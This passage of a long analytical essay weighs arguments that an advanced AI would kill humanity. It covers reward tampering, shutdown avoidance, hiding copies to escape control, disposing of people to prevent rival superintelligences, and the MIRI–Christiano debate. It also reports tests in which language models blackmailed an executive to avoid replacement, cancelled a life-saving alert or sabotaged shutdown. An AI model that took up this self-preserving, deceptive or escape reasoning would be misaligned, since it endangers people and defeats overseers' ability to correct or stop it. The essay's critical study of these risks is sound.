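Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made a more detailed case in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (*AI Magazine*, 2022). They ask what an agent that learns from rewards would conclude about where the rewards come from.

In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how well the world is doing. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two explanations equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. When the reward goes up, it learns that it can get more reward by controlling what the camera sees, which makes anyone who might move the paper a threat to its reward.

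The argument depends on six assumptions. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimated how likely each is to fail for at least a certain share of very advanced agents. He deliberately chose figures that favoured the optimists.

| Assumption | Chance that it fails | For at least this share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations of how its world works | 10% | 5% |
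| 2. It understands what learning costs and gains, and acts rationally on this | 40% | 40% |
| 3. It has no strong initial leaning towards the explanation its designers intended | 25% | 35% |
| 4. Testing the two explanations costs it little | 30% | 30% |
| 5. What theory cannot rule out is probably possible for an agent with enough ways to act | 15% | 10% |
| 6. It can probably beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win | 5% | 1% |

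By Cohen's estimates, the second, third and fourth assumptions are the weakest. Neth's doubts about the off-switch game also apply to the second, because an agent that can rationally avoid information might never run the test with the piece of paper. Cohen put the chance that every such agent would break at least one assumption at no more than 10 per cent. After adding the chances that laws or a powerful group would stop people building these agents, and that nobody would be careless enough to build them, he gave humanity at most a 61 per cent chance of survival.

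Critics objected more strongly to the idea that the agent wants reward at all. Training by reward strengthens whatever behaviour earned it, so a program trained to win at chess may end up trying to win at chess without any interest in the reward itself. Cohen accepts this for chess, but argues that a program repeatedly given unfamiliar video games, with fifty plays of each, could do well only by working out what produces reward and then doing it. This shows that a capable agent must be able to reason about reward, but not that reward is its final goal, since a person can chase a high score because she likes games.

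Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that the agent would secure its reward by eliminating potential threats and using all available energy to protect its computer, both of which would lead to deaths. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, people die because the agent outcompetes them for energy and leaves none for growing food. In the usual resource argument, the AI uses energy to make more of something. This agent uses it for security, and no amount is enough, because another wall or spare camera always makes the reward slightly more certain.

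This fills a gap that Omohundro and Bostrom had left at step 4. An agent that cares only about its reward will not settle for a precaution that works 99.99 per cent of the time if a better one is available. Step 3 still limits what the agent can do. Cohen does not expect an AI of only human ability to threaten humanity's survival, except by helping people build something more advanced, because a human-level AI would have to withstand every attempt to shut it off, including attacks with conventional weapons.

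Engineers may also be able to remove the motive. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, analyses when an agent has an instrumental goal of tampering with its reward and describes design principles that would prevent this. Hutter worked on both papers, which are compatible because one describes a danger in a familiar design and the other describes how to change that design.

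### Do most goals really favour staying on?

All these arguments rely on some form of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which several theorems appear to support. For example, Saklakov finds that a misaligned AI will seek to avoid shutdown under almost any reward function, in line with earlier results.

A simple count shows where "almost any" comes from. Suppose an AI's future could end in 1,000 ways. It is off in one of them, and the other 999 require it to keep running. If each ending is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, the chance that it prefers being off is 1 in 1,000.

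In his 2024 paper *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis by asking what agents with randomly assigned desires would do. He found that they would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires, and give them more choices later. He found no similar tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the leanings he did find support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. David Thorstad, a critic of high estimates of existential risk, argued the same year that the leading theorems about power-seeking do not show that AIs are likely to disempower humanity.

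These objections do not refute step 1. Whether an AI has lasting goals depends on what its makers train it to do, and companies want agents that can run long projects. Because training does not pick goals at random, the theorems are weaker evidence, since real goals may cluster where a random draw would rarely land. Until someone finds out where they cluster, this gives no more reason for reassurance than for alarm. The objections do weaken step 2 as a general law. An AI with a lasting goal might not mind being switched off, for example if it expected its replacement to do the work better.

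They matter most at steps 3 and 4. In the example with 1,000 endings, the AI could stay on by hiding a copy, winning its operators' trust or killing them. All three might leave it running, so counting the endings that require it to run gives no reason to expect killing over the other two. If anything, a preference for keeping options open is a reason not to kill, because the AI can spare people today and still kill them next year, but it can't bring them back. To reverse this, a defender of the interference argument would have to show that living people are likely to close off more of the AI's options than their deaths would, which is a claim about how dangerous people are and not about goals in general.

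### The executive in the server room

Until recently, nobody could test any of this on a machine that could understand what replacement meant. *Agentic Misalignment*, a study published in June 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers. The researchers gave each model control of a fictional company's email account and a harmless business goal. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of the runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

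In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen to survive, and the model could cancel the automatic alert to the emergency services. Most of the models canceled it in at least some runs, which would have left him to die.

The researchers called this second scenario extremely contrived. They had removed most of the harmless ways a model could protect its goal, and had placed the incriminating facts side by side in a short set of emails, which might lead a model to treat them as a cue. They said they knew of no case of such behaviour in real use. Telling the models not to endanger people reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 6.5 per cent of the runs where it wrote that it thought it was in a test, compared with 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation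 was real.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised this kind of research more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it with the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, which relied too much on striking anecdotes, often lacked proper controls, and described the animals' behaviour in terms of human intentions. The first complaint applies less to the Anthropic study, which ran many trials and included comparison cases, than to a single alarming transcript. The third does apply, because the model's training data included many stories about computers that turn on their operators, and it may have been continuing one. An AI that acts out such a story while controlling real systems is still dangerous, but its behaviour is then weak evidence of what it would do in other situations.

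Other researchers have also reported models that evaded or sabotaged attempts to shut them down in tests.

The results count against LeCun's claim that machines will not protect themselves unless someone builds in the drive. They are evidence for step 2, and the server room is some evidence for step 5, since some models cancelled an alert warning that a man would die. But the study provides almost no evidence about steps 3 and 4. Cancelling the alert took one action, required no planning for retaliation, and removed the one man who had ordered the replacement. As with Omohundro's roboticist, a motive for killing one person does not explain killing everyone. No experiment has shown a model comparing the extermination of a species with the alternatives, and a test that only lets a model send a blackmail letter or cancel an alarm could not show it.

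## How did the danger of a second superintelligence enter MIRI's case?

The executive in Anthropic's test was a threat to the model because he could replace it. He would be less of a threat to an AI with copies on machines that nobody could find, and MIRI expects a superintelligence to make such copies. The remaining version of the argument is that people are a danger to the AI because they could build a rival superintelligence.

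Parts of this idea were already in print. Omohundro predicted in 2012 that uncontrolled systems would destroy any competing systems, and Bostrom imagined an AI that attacks humanity and its automatic defences at the same time. Both described opponents that already exist and could fight, whereas the argument about a second superintelligence concerns a machine that nobody has built yet.

Yudkowsky considered the same danger from the human side in his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argued that a team with a powerful AI that did what they wanted would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was an AI that burns all the world's graphics processors, the chips that AI runs on. He offered it as an illustration of how much power the job would take, not as a plan. But people survive in this example, and an AI that wanted to prevent rivals for its own sake could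 also destroy the chips without killing humanity.

*But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Yudkowsky's colleague Soares (2023), gives the danger of a rival superintelligence as a reason for an AI to kill everyone. Soares did not claim that his points were original. He was collecting ones that people had regularly made in comments and that were probably somewhere in the "sequences", the long series of essays with which Yudkowsky founded the forum LessWrong. He did not say who first made the point about rivals, so the idea is older than 2023 but hard to date.

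### Two reasons where one would do

Soares wrote the essay as a conversation with a doubter who thinks an AI might leave people alone. He limited the discussion to an AI that gives people's lives no weight.

Soares starts with Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms and quickly turns to energy. He recalls that burning the living matter on a square metre of the Earth's surface yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. The figures in his 2016 paper with Benson-Tilsen give the same ratio. An AI could use the extra energy to think or build faster, and so launch its space probes sooner. Because the universe is expanding, every delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach.

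The doubter replies that Earth has very little energy compared with the rest of the universe, so the AI might as well mine asteroids. Soares answers first that the Sun holds a great deal of energy, and if the AI encloses it in a shell of collectors or pulls it apart, the Earth freezes. Second, as he and Benson-Tilsen had argued in 2016, an indifferent AI would harvest the living world too, as long as that yielded more energy than it took to collect.

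The answer about the Sun is much stronger than the other. By the 2016 figures, all the living matter on land holds about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 40 millionths of a second. An AI that had enclosed the Sun would gain almost nothing by burning it, so the living world is worth using as fuel only while the AI is confined to the Earth. Losing the Sun would kill people however little their bodies were worth as fuel.

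Soares then says that these answers are enough to show that the AI kills us, if its goals are unrelated to ours and more resources would help it achieve them. He brings in the rival reason only after this, as evidence that the outcome is "overdetermined", meaning it has more than one sufficient cause. He writes that a humanity that has just produced one superintelligence "has the potential to cough up another superintelligence, if left unchecked". People might stand no chance against the first AI by themselves, but the next one they built could in principle be a problem for it.

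A second reason makes a conclusion more likely only if it can hold when the first fails. If each reason alone gives a 90 per cent chance that an indifferent AI would kill everyone, and the reasons are otherwise independent, together they give a 99 per cent chance. But if there is a 30 per cent chance that the AI cares about people just enough to spare them, whatever the resources or the risk, the probability is 63 per cent with one reason and 69 per cent with both. Further reasons of this kind could not raise it above 70 per cent, because they all depend on step 5 of the interference argument.

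Soares acknowledges at the end of his essay that it does not establish step 5. He says there that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals. He repeats in the comments that the case for expecting everyone to die needs this further argument.

### When the killing would happen

The danger of a rival superintelligence also affects when the AI would kill humanity. The doubter in Soares's essay points out that people don't kill all the cows. Soares replies that people keep cows because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful, and that the horse population fell dramatically after the automobile was invented. The remaining horses are kept because some people like them.

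This is his answer to the hope that trade would protect people, which Salib and Goldstein later defended. He expects an AI to take people apart once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. In a footnote he adds that the better partner might be an unpaid drone. He then corrects the timing, saying the AI would act earlier, "so that we don't create other AIs".

If he is right, the AI would kill its trading partners while they were still worth trading with, because they might build a rival superintelligence. This reason, like the interference argument in general, matters most after the AI can manage without human workers and before it is secure. The resource argument has no such deadline, because the Sun's energy will still be available in a thousand years.

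### Taking people apart or guarding them

Step 4 requires comparing killing everyone with milder precautions, which Omohundro and Bostrom did not do. Soares does, but in only two sentences.

One alternative he considers is that the AI builds all its infrastructure to withstand whatever superintelligence people produce next. The other, in a footnote, is that it monitors people everywhere, but it would then have to detect and stop every attempt to build a rival while people tried to evade the monitoring. He asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" and thinks it would be easier to take people apart for their materials.

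The comparison between guarding people and disassembling them relies partly on the resource argument. Guarding them only uses up resources, while disassembling them makes up for the effort if the AI wants the materials. If it has no use for them, killing people gains it only safety. Disassembly is also easy only if the AI has the machinery for it. One reader objected that the usual talk of taking people apart for atoms depends on an extremely efficient form of nanotechnology that may never be possible. Without a weapon like that, the AI would have to win a war to kill eight billion people, and Soares would have to count the risk of losing it as a drawback of killing.

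In the comments, Carl Shulman, whose 2010 paper was about when an AI would fight and when it would bargain, objected to the footnote. He argued that several superintelligent AI police for each human would use little energy compared with what people need to stay alive, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. The police could also maintain the humans' habitat and control its technical equipment. To supply them, the AI would only have to make more copies of the "impregnable" machines it already used everywhere else.

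This depends heavily on the stage the AI has reached. Suppose the AI uses far more resources than Shulman proposed and gives each of eight billion people ten guards that each use 1,000 watts, about ten times what a resting person uses. The guards would need 80 trillion watts, more than twenty times the electricity the world now generates. An AI that depended on today's power stations could not run them. The Sun gives off about 380 trillion trillion watts, so an AI that had enclosed it would need about a fifth of a trillionth of that power for the same guards.

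Shulman is therefore right that guarding people would take few of the AI's resources once it is very powerful. But in his footnote, Soares worries mainly that clever people would find a gap in the guard. Suppose there were a one-in-a-million chance that the guards would ever miss a rival, and that the rival would then take half of everything. The AI's expected loss would be half a millionth of its resources, over two million times what the guards use. An AI that cared only about its resources would put far more of them into better guards, and if it could not improve the guards, it would prefer that there were no people left to guard.

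Shulman and Soares were therefore disputing different premises. Shulman calculated the resources that guarding would take, but addressed its reliability only with the word "impregnable". Soares asserted that guarding is unreliable, but did not estimate how often it would fail. Paul Christiano, another researcher who replied to the essay, suggested that the AI could keep the chance of serious trouble well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources, but he did not derive these figures.

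Soares and Shulman also disagreed about which AI they were discussing. Soares replied to an earlier comment of Shulman's by adding a sentence to the top of the essay saying that it concerns only a truly indifferent AI. If such an AI has no use for living people, even guards that take very few resources are a waste. Shulman answered that an AI that cares nothing for people might still have some use for them, as trading partners or as objects of scientific study. It might also be unsure how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. The benefit of keeping people alive could be tiny and still justify spending less than a trillionth of the AI's resources on guards, provided that the guards worked.

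### How hard is it to build another one?

Whether guards would work depends partly on what it takes to build a superintelligence. If it takes enormous data centres and the most advanced chips, the AI can confiscate the chips and guard the few sites that could make more, without having to watch eight billion people.

An AI trying to prevent rivals would have a harder task if a superintelligence could run on ordinary computers. Soares thinks something like this is possible. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, he told the host, Spencer Greenberg, that an escaping superintelligence would make smaller versions of itself that run on computers nobody knew could run AI. This would make the AI very hard to switch off. People might also be able to run a rival on machines the AI had overlooked, although running a small copy of a finished system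 is much easier than creating one from scratch.

Even then, the AI could take away every computer. A great many people would die, because modern farming, medicine and transport depend on computers. But most of these deaths would be a side effect of the precaution, and the survivors would pose very little threat. This is another reason why the rival version supports a prediction of mass death better than one of extinction.

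Another reader doubted that humanity would be the main source of rivals, since a superintelligence would be much better than people at building new superintelligences. If so, the length of the first AI's lead matters a great deal. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that its abilities double every month and that a rival project improves just as fast but starts later. A one-month lead would make the first AI twice as capable as the rival, which gives it good reason to worry. A one-year lead would make it 4,096 times as capable.

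Soares wrote of a humanity that has "just finished" producing a superintelligence, and his argument is most convincing at that point, when other laboratories may be only a few months behind. The danger from a rival fades as the first AI pulls ahead. The first AI's improvement must stop somewhere, so latecomers could eventually match the quality of its thinking, but by then it would hold most of the territory, energy and factories. To reverse that advantage, people would have to build a rival in secret on a planet the first AI controlled.

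The argument also assumes a single AI in charge, as one commenter pointed out. If twenty superintelligences already exist, people who build another add only one more competitor, and no single AI gains much by killing everyone to prevent that. Other readers answered that several AIs could agree to divide the world among themselves and leave humanity out, much as the European colonial powers took over other people's countries while fighting one another. But those AIs would need a motive other than preventing rivals, because they would have already accepted living with them.

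### The reasons in 2025

After Soares's essay, MIRI still relied mainly on the arguments about resources and side effects. The first two rows of the table below date from before the argument about a rival superintelligence appeared in MIRI's published case. The numbers show the order in which each writer or speaker gave his reasons.

| Date | Text or interview | Why people die | How people threaten the AI |
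|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk | The AI uses their atoms | They don't, because nobody can oppose it |
| 2010 | Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues | The AI takes the resources they need | They could destroy it, so it pretends to be friendly |
| 2023 | *But why would the AI kill us?* | 1. Energy from living things and the Sun; 2. prevention of a rival | They could build a second superintelligence |
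| February 2025 | MIRI's *The Problem* | Chiefly the side effects of the AI's industry | They may be no threat, though the AI would probably remove rivals if that were easy |
| October 2025 | Soares's interview with Clearer Thinking | Side effects of the AI's infrastructure | They could try to switch it off, so it hides and escapes |
| October 2025 | Yudkowsky's interview, summarised by Shortform | 1. Heat from industry; 2. use of their atoms; 3. removal of a threat | They have nuclear weapons and could build a rival |

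Greenberg asked Soares for the basic argument that a superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares replied that very smart machines would rearrange the world for their own odd purposes and that "we die as a side effect". He later compared people to ants that die under skyscrapers. He did not mention a rival superintelligence in this explanation.

Greenberg asked why people couldn't simply unplug the AI. Soares thought the world would be safer if every data centre had an off switch and people monitored them all for danger. But he said a superintelligence would hide any problem until it was too late, and would leave the data centre its owners thought it was in. In this argument, the threat of shutdown gives an AI a reason to deceive people and escape, but not to kill them. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues had given shutdown the same role fifteen years earlier.

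Yudkowsky included threats among his reasons that month on *Modern Wisdom*, Chris Williamson's podcast. According to Shortform, which sells summaries of books and podcasts, he first described factories and power plants multiplying until their heat made the Earth unlivable. He then said that an AI might use people for energy or carbon, and that it might see them as able to threaten its goals with nuclear weapons or a rival superintelligence. The order of these reasons is weaker evidence here than in Soares's essay, because Shortform may have rearranged them when condensing the conversation. Yudkowsky also expected the AI to avoid provoking a shutdown until it could survive without people, which agrees with what Soares told Greenberg.

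Nuclear weapons, unlike a rival superintelligence, already exist, and an AI whose factories were all on Earth would have reason to fear them. But only nine countries have them, and few people control their use. An AI that could disable the weapons or take over their launch systems would not need to kill anyone else to remove the threat. Knowledge of how to build AI is much harder to remove, because thousands of engineers have it and many more could learn it from what they have published.

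Between 2006 and 2025, the argument that an AI would kill humanity to prevent a rival superintelligence went from having no place in MIRI's main account to being a regular but secondary reason. It gained the most prominence in 2023, when Soares presented it alongside the resource argument, though in 2025 he could still explain the basic case without it. In MIRI's account, the AI still had to avoid shutdown early on, but the risk that people would build another superintelligence had replaced shutdown as a motive for killing everyone.

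## Would an AI that had already won bother to kill?

MIRI expects a superintelligence to become so powerful that people no longer threaten it. Between 2022 and 2024, Soares and Yudkowsky argued with other people worried about AI over whether such a superintelligence would still kill humanity. Their main opponent was Paul Christiano, who had led language model alignment research at OpenAI. He thought that letting AIs take over would be a terrible mistake, but he doubted that a victorious AI would gain enough from killing people to make their deaths nearly certain.

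### Why people don't trade with ants

Some people hope that a powerful AI would trade with humanity instead of killing it. A common reply is that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants* (January 2023), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked why we don't.

Grace thinks ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, keeping insects off crops or carrying glue into cracks, and that nobody could force them to do it. She therefore rejects the usual explanation for why we don't trade with ants, which is that they have nothing we want and that we could just take it if they did. She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, so they might work for $5. A colony can strip about 70 grams of meat a day from a carcass, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh.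 A human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

According to Grace, we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. They may also be unable to remember a promise for five minutes. People and AIs can talk to each other, so communication would not be an obstacle for them.

In her simplest example of a bargain, people who could tell the ants in a house to leave could put a plate of honey in the garden for them instead of killing them. We kill ants partly because we can't warn them. An AI that wanted people to stop building rivals could tell them so, and most people would have good reason to obey. But people, unlike ants, can pretend to comply, and some might go on building in secret, so the AI would still have to check.

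Grace accepts that ants can do things people can't, and that people may eventually have no such advantage over AIs. She thinks people might still be useful in some niches for a while, even after losing all power. Once those uses run out, people's survival depends on how much an AI would lose by leaving them alone.

### How much would killing gain?

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in response to Grace. In a comment, Christiano said Soares should discuss quantities, starting with how many resources an AI would gain by killing humanity. Christiano guessed that the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's total resources.

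Most of this comes from the side-effect argument, which Christiano thought more plausible and more important than the idea that the AI would enclose the Sun. Keeping the Earth livable while it built its industry would slow the AI by something like a month rather than a year.

An AI that delayed for a month would lose the galaxies that moved out of reach in that time. Galaxies move out of reach over billions of years. If ten billion years is a reasonable timescale, a month is about one part in 120 billion, which is within Christiano's range. He added that MIRI's view of how fast AI would develop implies a delay of hours or days. A day's delay would lose about a quarter of a trillionth, so the faster an AI can develop, the less it gives up by being careful.

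Killing people would also let the AI burn the living world for energy, but Christiano called the benefit negligible compared with the delay.

He then turned to security, where the interference argument applies. He thought the security benefit of killing people would also be negligible for a very powerful AI, because he estimated that it could keep the chance of serious trouble below one in a billion by using a trillionth of its resources. If serious trouble meant losing a tenth of everything, the expected loss would be less than a ten-billionth of the total.

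If killing people gains the AI so little, even a very weak preference can outweigh the gain. Suppose that killing everyone would gain the AI a hundred-billionth of its resources:

- An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive spares them, because it values them a hundred times more than what it would gain.
- An AI that gives their lives no weight at all kills them, because a hundred-billionth is more than nothing.
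- An AI that would pay a billionth to be rid of people kills them too, but mostly because it dislikes them.

Christiano called this the real crux, and complained that neither the essay nor Soares's earlier writing dealt with it.

He used human spending to show how weak the preference could be. The world produces roughly $100 trillion of goods and services a year. A trillionth of that is $100, and the same share of a $50,000 income is five millionths of a cent. A billionth of world output is $100,000, which might employ one or two people. Humanity spends far more than $100 a year on protecting the environment, honouring gods that many people are fairly sure don't exist, and even treating fictional characters well.

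### Why Christiano still expected billions of deaths

Despite this, Christiano thought that an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. He told Soares that the essay did a bad job of explaining why the chance was closer to 50 per cent than to 1 per cent. He thought an AI that didn't care about people at all might kill them for resources, but he considered this less likely than three other causes.

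The most likely reason for killing people was a war between AIs. Expanding a few days sooner hardly helps AIs as a group, but it may help one of them win. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their factories every ten days, and one stops for three days to build shelters for people. The other then has 23 per cent more factories. If both had stopped for three days, together they would have lost less than a trillionth of the galaxies they could reach. In such a war, people die because protecting them takes time or land that one of the AIs needs, not because they threaten it.

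The next cause was a weak AI trying to take over. It might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or it might be unable to make sure people were harmless without killing them. This is the interference argument, which Christiano accepted for an AI at this stage.

A tiny preference for people's survival would not restrain such an AI, as Greenblatt also argues in his notes. Suppose an AI would give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, but sparing them would reduce its chance of taking over from 90 to 89.9 per cent. On average, it would lose a thousandth of everything it hoped to win, a million times more than it was willing to give up. The table compares this with the other examples for the same AI. Its first two rows use invented numbers.

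| Situation | What sparing people costs the AI | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| It is still trying to take over, and sparing people lowers its chance by 0.1 percentage points | About a thousandth of everything | Kills them |
| It is racing an equal rival, and three days' delay cuts its share from 50 to 45 per cent | About a twentieth of everything | Lets them die |
| It has won, and keeping the Earth livable delays it by a month | About a hundred-billionth of everything | Spares them |

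The remaining reason Christiano gave for an AI to kill people was that its preferences might happen to conflict with human survival. It might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or it might not like people. It might also be impatient. If an AI valued everything it would get next month at nine tenths of what it would be worth today, it would count a month's delay as losing a tenth of everything.

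Christiano did not derive the 50 per cent from these causes, and said he hadn't thought much about the question. He considered the risk unacceptable whether it was 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and he cared whether humanity would build a flourishing civilisation as well as whether people would die. Greenblatt also replied to the essay and gave his own rough odds.

### What Soares answered

Soares agreed that he didn't think about this much, and repeated that his essay was only about an indifferent AI. Christiano's arithmetic doesn't refute the essay's claim, because an indifferent AI would kill people for any gain, however small. But the smaller the gain, the more indifferent the AI has to be for the argument to work. If killing people gained the AI a tenth of its resources, Soares would only need to show that it values their survival at less than that. But for a gain of a trillionth, he has to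 show that it essentially doesn't care about them at all.

Soares also disagreed with Christiano about war. He expected one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he didn't expect AIs to fight over resources for long. If he is right, war, which Christiano thought the most likely cause of mass death, becomes less likely, and the period in which a weak AI might kill people for its own safety probably becomes shorter. Soares's argument then depends even more on the winner being completely indifferent to humans.

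He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". He didn't expect this to save anyone, because the AI might replace people with something that suited its preferences better. He pointed out that humans who set out to preserve nature might change it deeply, for example to stop wild animals from suffering. Animals that no longer hunted or starved might please us, but they would be different from the ones we set out to preserve.

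Soares had said that he cared little about whether humanity kept a small corner of the universe compared with what happened to the rest. Carl Shulman objected that this changed the subject, since most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that AI would almost certainly kill them. Shulman agreed with almost all of Christiano's comment, so he thought it was misleading to frighten people with this prediction. He compared it to climate activists claiming that missing the latest emissions target would soon kill everyone.

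Soares denied misleading anyone. He said that every plausible future he could see for humanity after such a takeover involved something he would "count pretty squarely" as death. He didn't think he had to qualify a warning that people would die because someone might later restore their minds from a recording.

### How much kindness is enough?

Christiano and Soares resumed their debate later in 2023, in the comments on another of Soares's essays. This time they focused on step 5 of the interference argument and on whether an AI would care about people at all.

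Christiano argued from how humans treat weaker creatures. He thought people cared a little about what actual cows want, not just about having attractive cows around, and he guessed that humanity would give more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak creatures happened to exist. Because humans are the only example we have of a smart mind, he found it odd that Soares and Yudkowsky seemed about 90 per cent sure that an AI would give less than a trillionth.

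One objection is that Christiano singled out kindness only because humans happen to have it, and that any species might imagine its own quirks are universal. He replied that this would be a fair criticism of someone who expected AIs to like art because humans do, since we ask about art only because we like it. But any species that built a powerful AI, kind or not, would ask whether the AI was going to kill them. Our kindness is therefore some evidence about the answer, though it comes from a single case.

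Yudkowsky, as Christiano summarised him, thought that human kindness resulted from many accidents of our history. For example, our ancestors traded favours, mostly dealt with relatives and allies, and used empathy to predict what others would do. An AI has a different history. Christiano answered that a list of separate causes, each making a species somewhat kinder, suggests that kindness can arise in many ways. Some of these ways are specific to AIs, because their makers train them to imitate people and reward them for behaving kindly.

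Christiano found one argument on the other side compelling, at least at first. Evolution shaped people's feelings when they were not very smart, so kindness could survive even where it gave them no advantage. But developers will keep training AIs as the AIs become smarter, and the training might remove any kindness that gets in the way. Christiano thought this would happen only if being kind made an AI do worse in training.

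Soares replied that there are many ways to care about the preferences of weaker beings, and most of them would not be good for us. An AI might give people whatever they wished for, and only the most careful might survive. He asked whether an AI that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. Christiano thought that someone trying to help a species that could talk would ask what it wanted, find out that it didn't want to die, and not kill it.

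Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that an AI's kindness would survive much reflection. He compared it to people's concern for the gods who supposedly made their crops grow, which faded when they understood the world better. An AI, he thought, might likewise decide that "existing people" was a confused category and prefer to be kind to some other sort of mind. Greenblatt thought this implied that humans who reflected for long enough would also choose to end the human species, which he found implausible.

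Soares and Habryka had partly moved away from the idea of a completely indifferent AI. Their AI starts with some concern for people and then transforms or replaces them. For that to kill people, the AI must also override what they say they want. Parents and governments often override people's wishes, so an AI could too, but its weak concern for people does not by itself make this likely.

### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

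Yudkowsky returned to the question in September 2024 with an essay first posted on Twitter, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He was answering "effective accelerationists", who want to develop AI as fast as possible. Some of them had argued that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large.

He calculated how much sunlight the Earth uses. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius *r* of 6.4 million metres, at a distance *d* of 150 billion metres. The share of sunlight that falls on it is

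πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a hole for the Earth would lose about half a billionth of its energy. Yudkowsky compared this with Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The same share of his $170 billion is $77, and Yudkowsky argued that Arnault would not send you that much just because he is rich.

This estimate is within the range that Christiano gave in 2023, so the two men roughly agreed on how small a share of its resources an AI would give up by sparing humanity. An AI with the resources of a hundred stars would give up a hundredth of that share.

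Yudkowsky's comparison works for an AI that is indifferent to killing, but less well for one that learned some aversion to it from the people who trained it. Arnault would probably not give a stranger $77, but he would not kill a stranger to get $77 either. An indifferent AI would treat refusing to give people sunlight the same as taking it away, but an AI with that aversion would not.

Yudkowsky also rejected the hope that comparative advantage would protect people, because the AI could probably make more with the Earth's sunlight than people could offer in return. The same objection applies to Salib and Goldstein's version of the argument. He compared the trade to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77 when he can get one more cheaply elsewhere. Grace had left open how long people would remain useful, but Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would have no reason to give up resources for them.

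Critics might reply that an AI could be satisfied with much less than all the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky thought AI companies would not stop after building an AI like that. He argued that if OpenAI built one that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also argued that training AIs on hard problems makes them persistent. During a security test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program, but a fault had kept the program from starting. The model found a different fault, started a new copy of the program, and had it print the answer.

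Yudkowsky added that an AI might end up with a hundred different preferences, and that at least one of them would probably always benefit from a little more energy. Christiano had used the same assumption to argue that an AI with many messy preferences is more likely to have at least one that favours keeping people alive. Both could be right about the same AI. It could want all the energy it could get and still leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, if it wanted people to live more than it wanted another half a billionth of the Sun's output.

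Yudkowsky stressed that he was refuting only the claim that the size of the solar system would keep people safe. He noted that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so an AI that wanted to keep people alive would not need a large solar system. On LessWrong, where the essay was also posted as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a reader quoted its statement that superintelligences that don't care about you will not spare you any sunlight, and agreed.

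The essay makes the resource argument. Its AI lets people die because it can use the sunlight, whether or not they can interfere.

### Would competition remove a little kindness?

The essay prompted a LessWrong discussion on 24 September 2024 about whether AIs would be slightly "nice". The person who started it copied out much of the 2023 exchange because the participants seemed tired of repeating themselves and the question was still unresolved. Some replies added new considerations.

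One reader pointed out that humans spend much more on eating animals than on protecting them. A tiny preference for people's welfare will not save them if the AI has a larger preference that their deaths would satisfy. This is a good objection to the idea that any amount of kindness would be enough. But people kill cows because they like beef, while Christiano's estimate concerned AIs that have no special use for humans.

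Another reader argued that competition would eliminate AIs' kindness. If many AIs build successors, the ones that devote nothing to people may seize more resources and eventually dominate. Greenblatt replied that competition need not have this effect, because a kind AI could foresee the problem, concentrate on gaining power first and act on its kindness later. However, he agreed that an all-out race could greatly increase the resources needed to keep people alive in the meantime, because they might need huge shelters while AI industry boiled the oceans. An AI that cared enough to devote only a billionth of its resources to people might not be able to build them. The argument has the same weakness in Christiano's war between AIs, since people have to survive the competition to benefit from the winner's kindness.

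Other readers thought that language models made some kindness in AIs more likely than it had seemed ten years earlier, when many people at MIRI expected AIs to learn mainly by trial and error. A model trained on human writing starts out with something like the human range of kindness, from people who create nature reserves to people who commit genocide. Later training could shift the model either way.

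### An offer to an AI that cannot be sure

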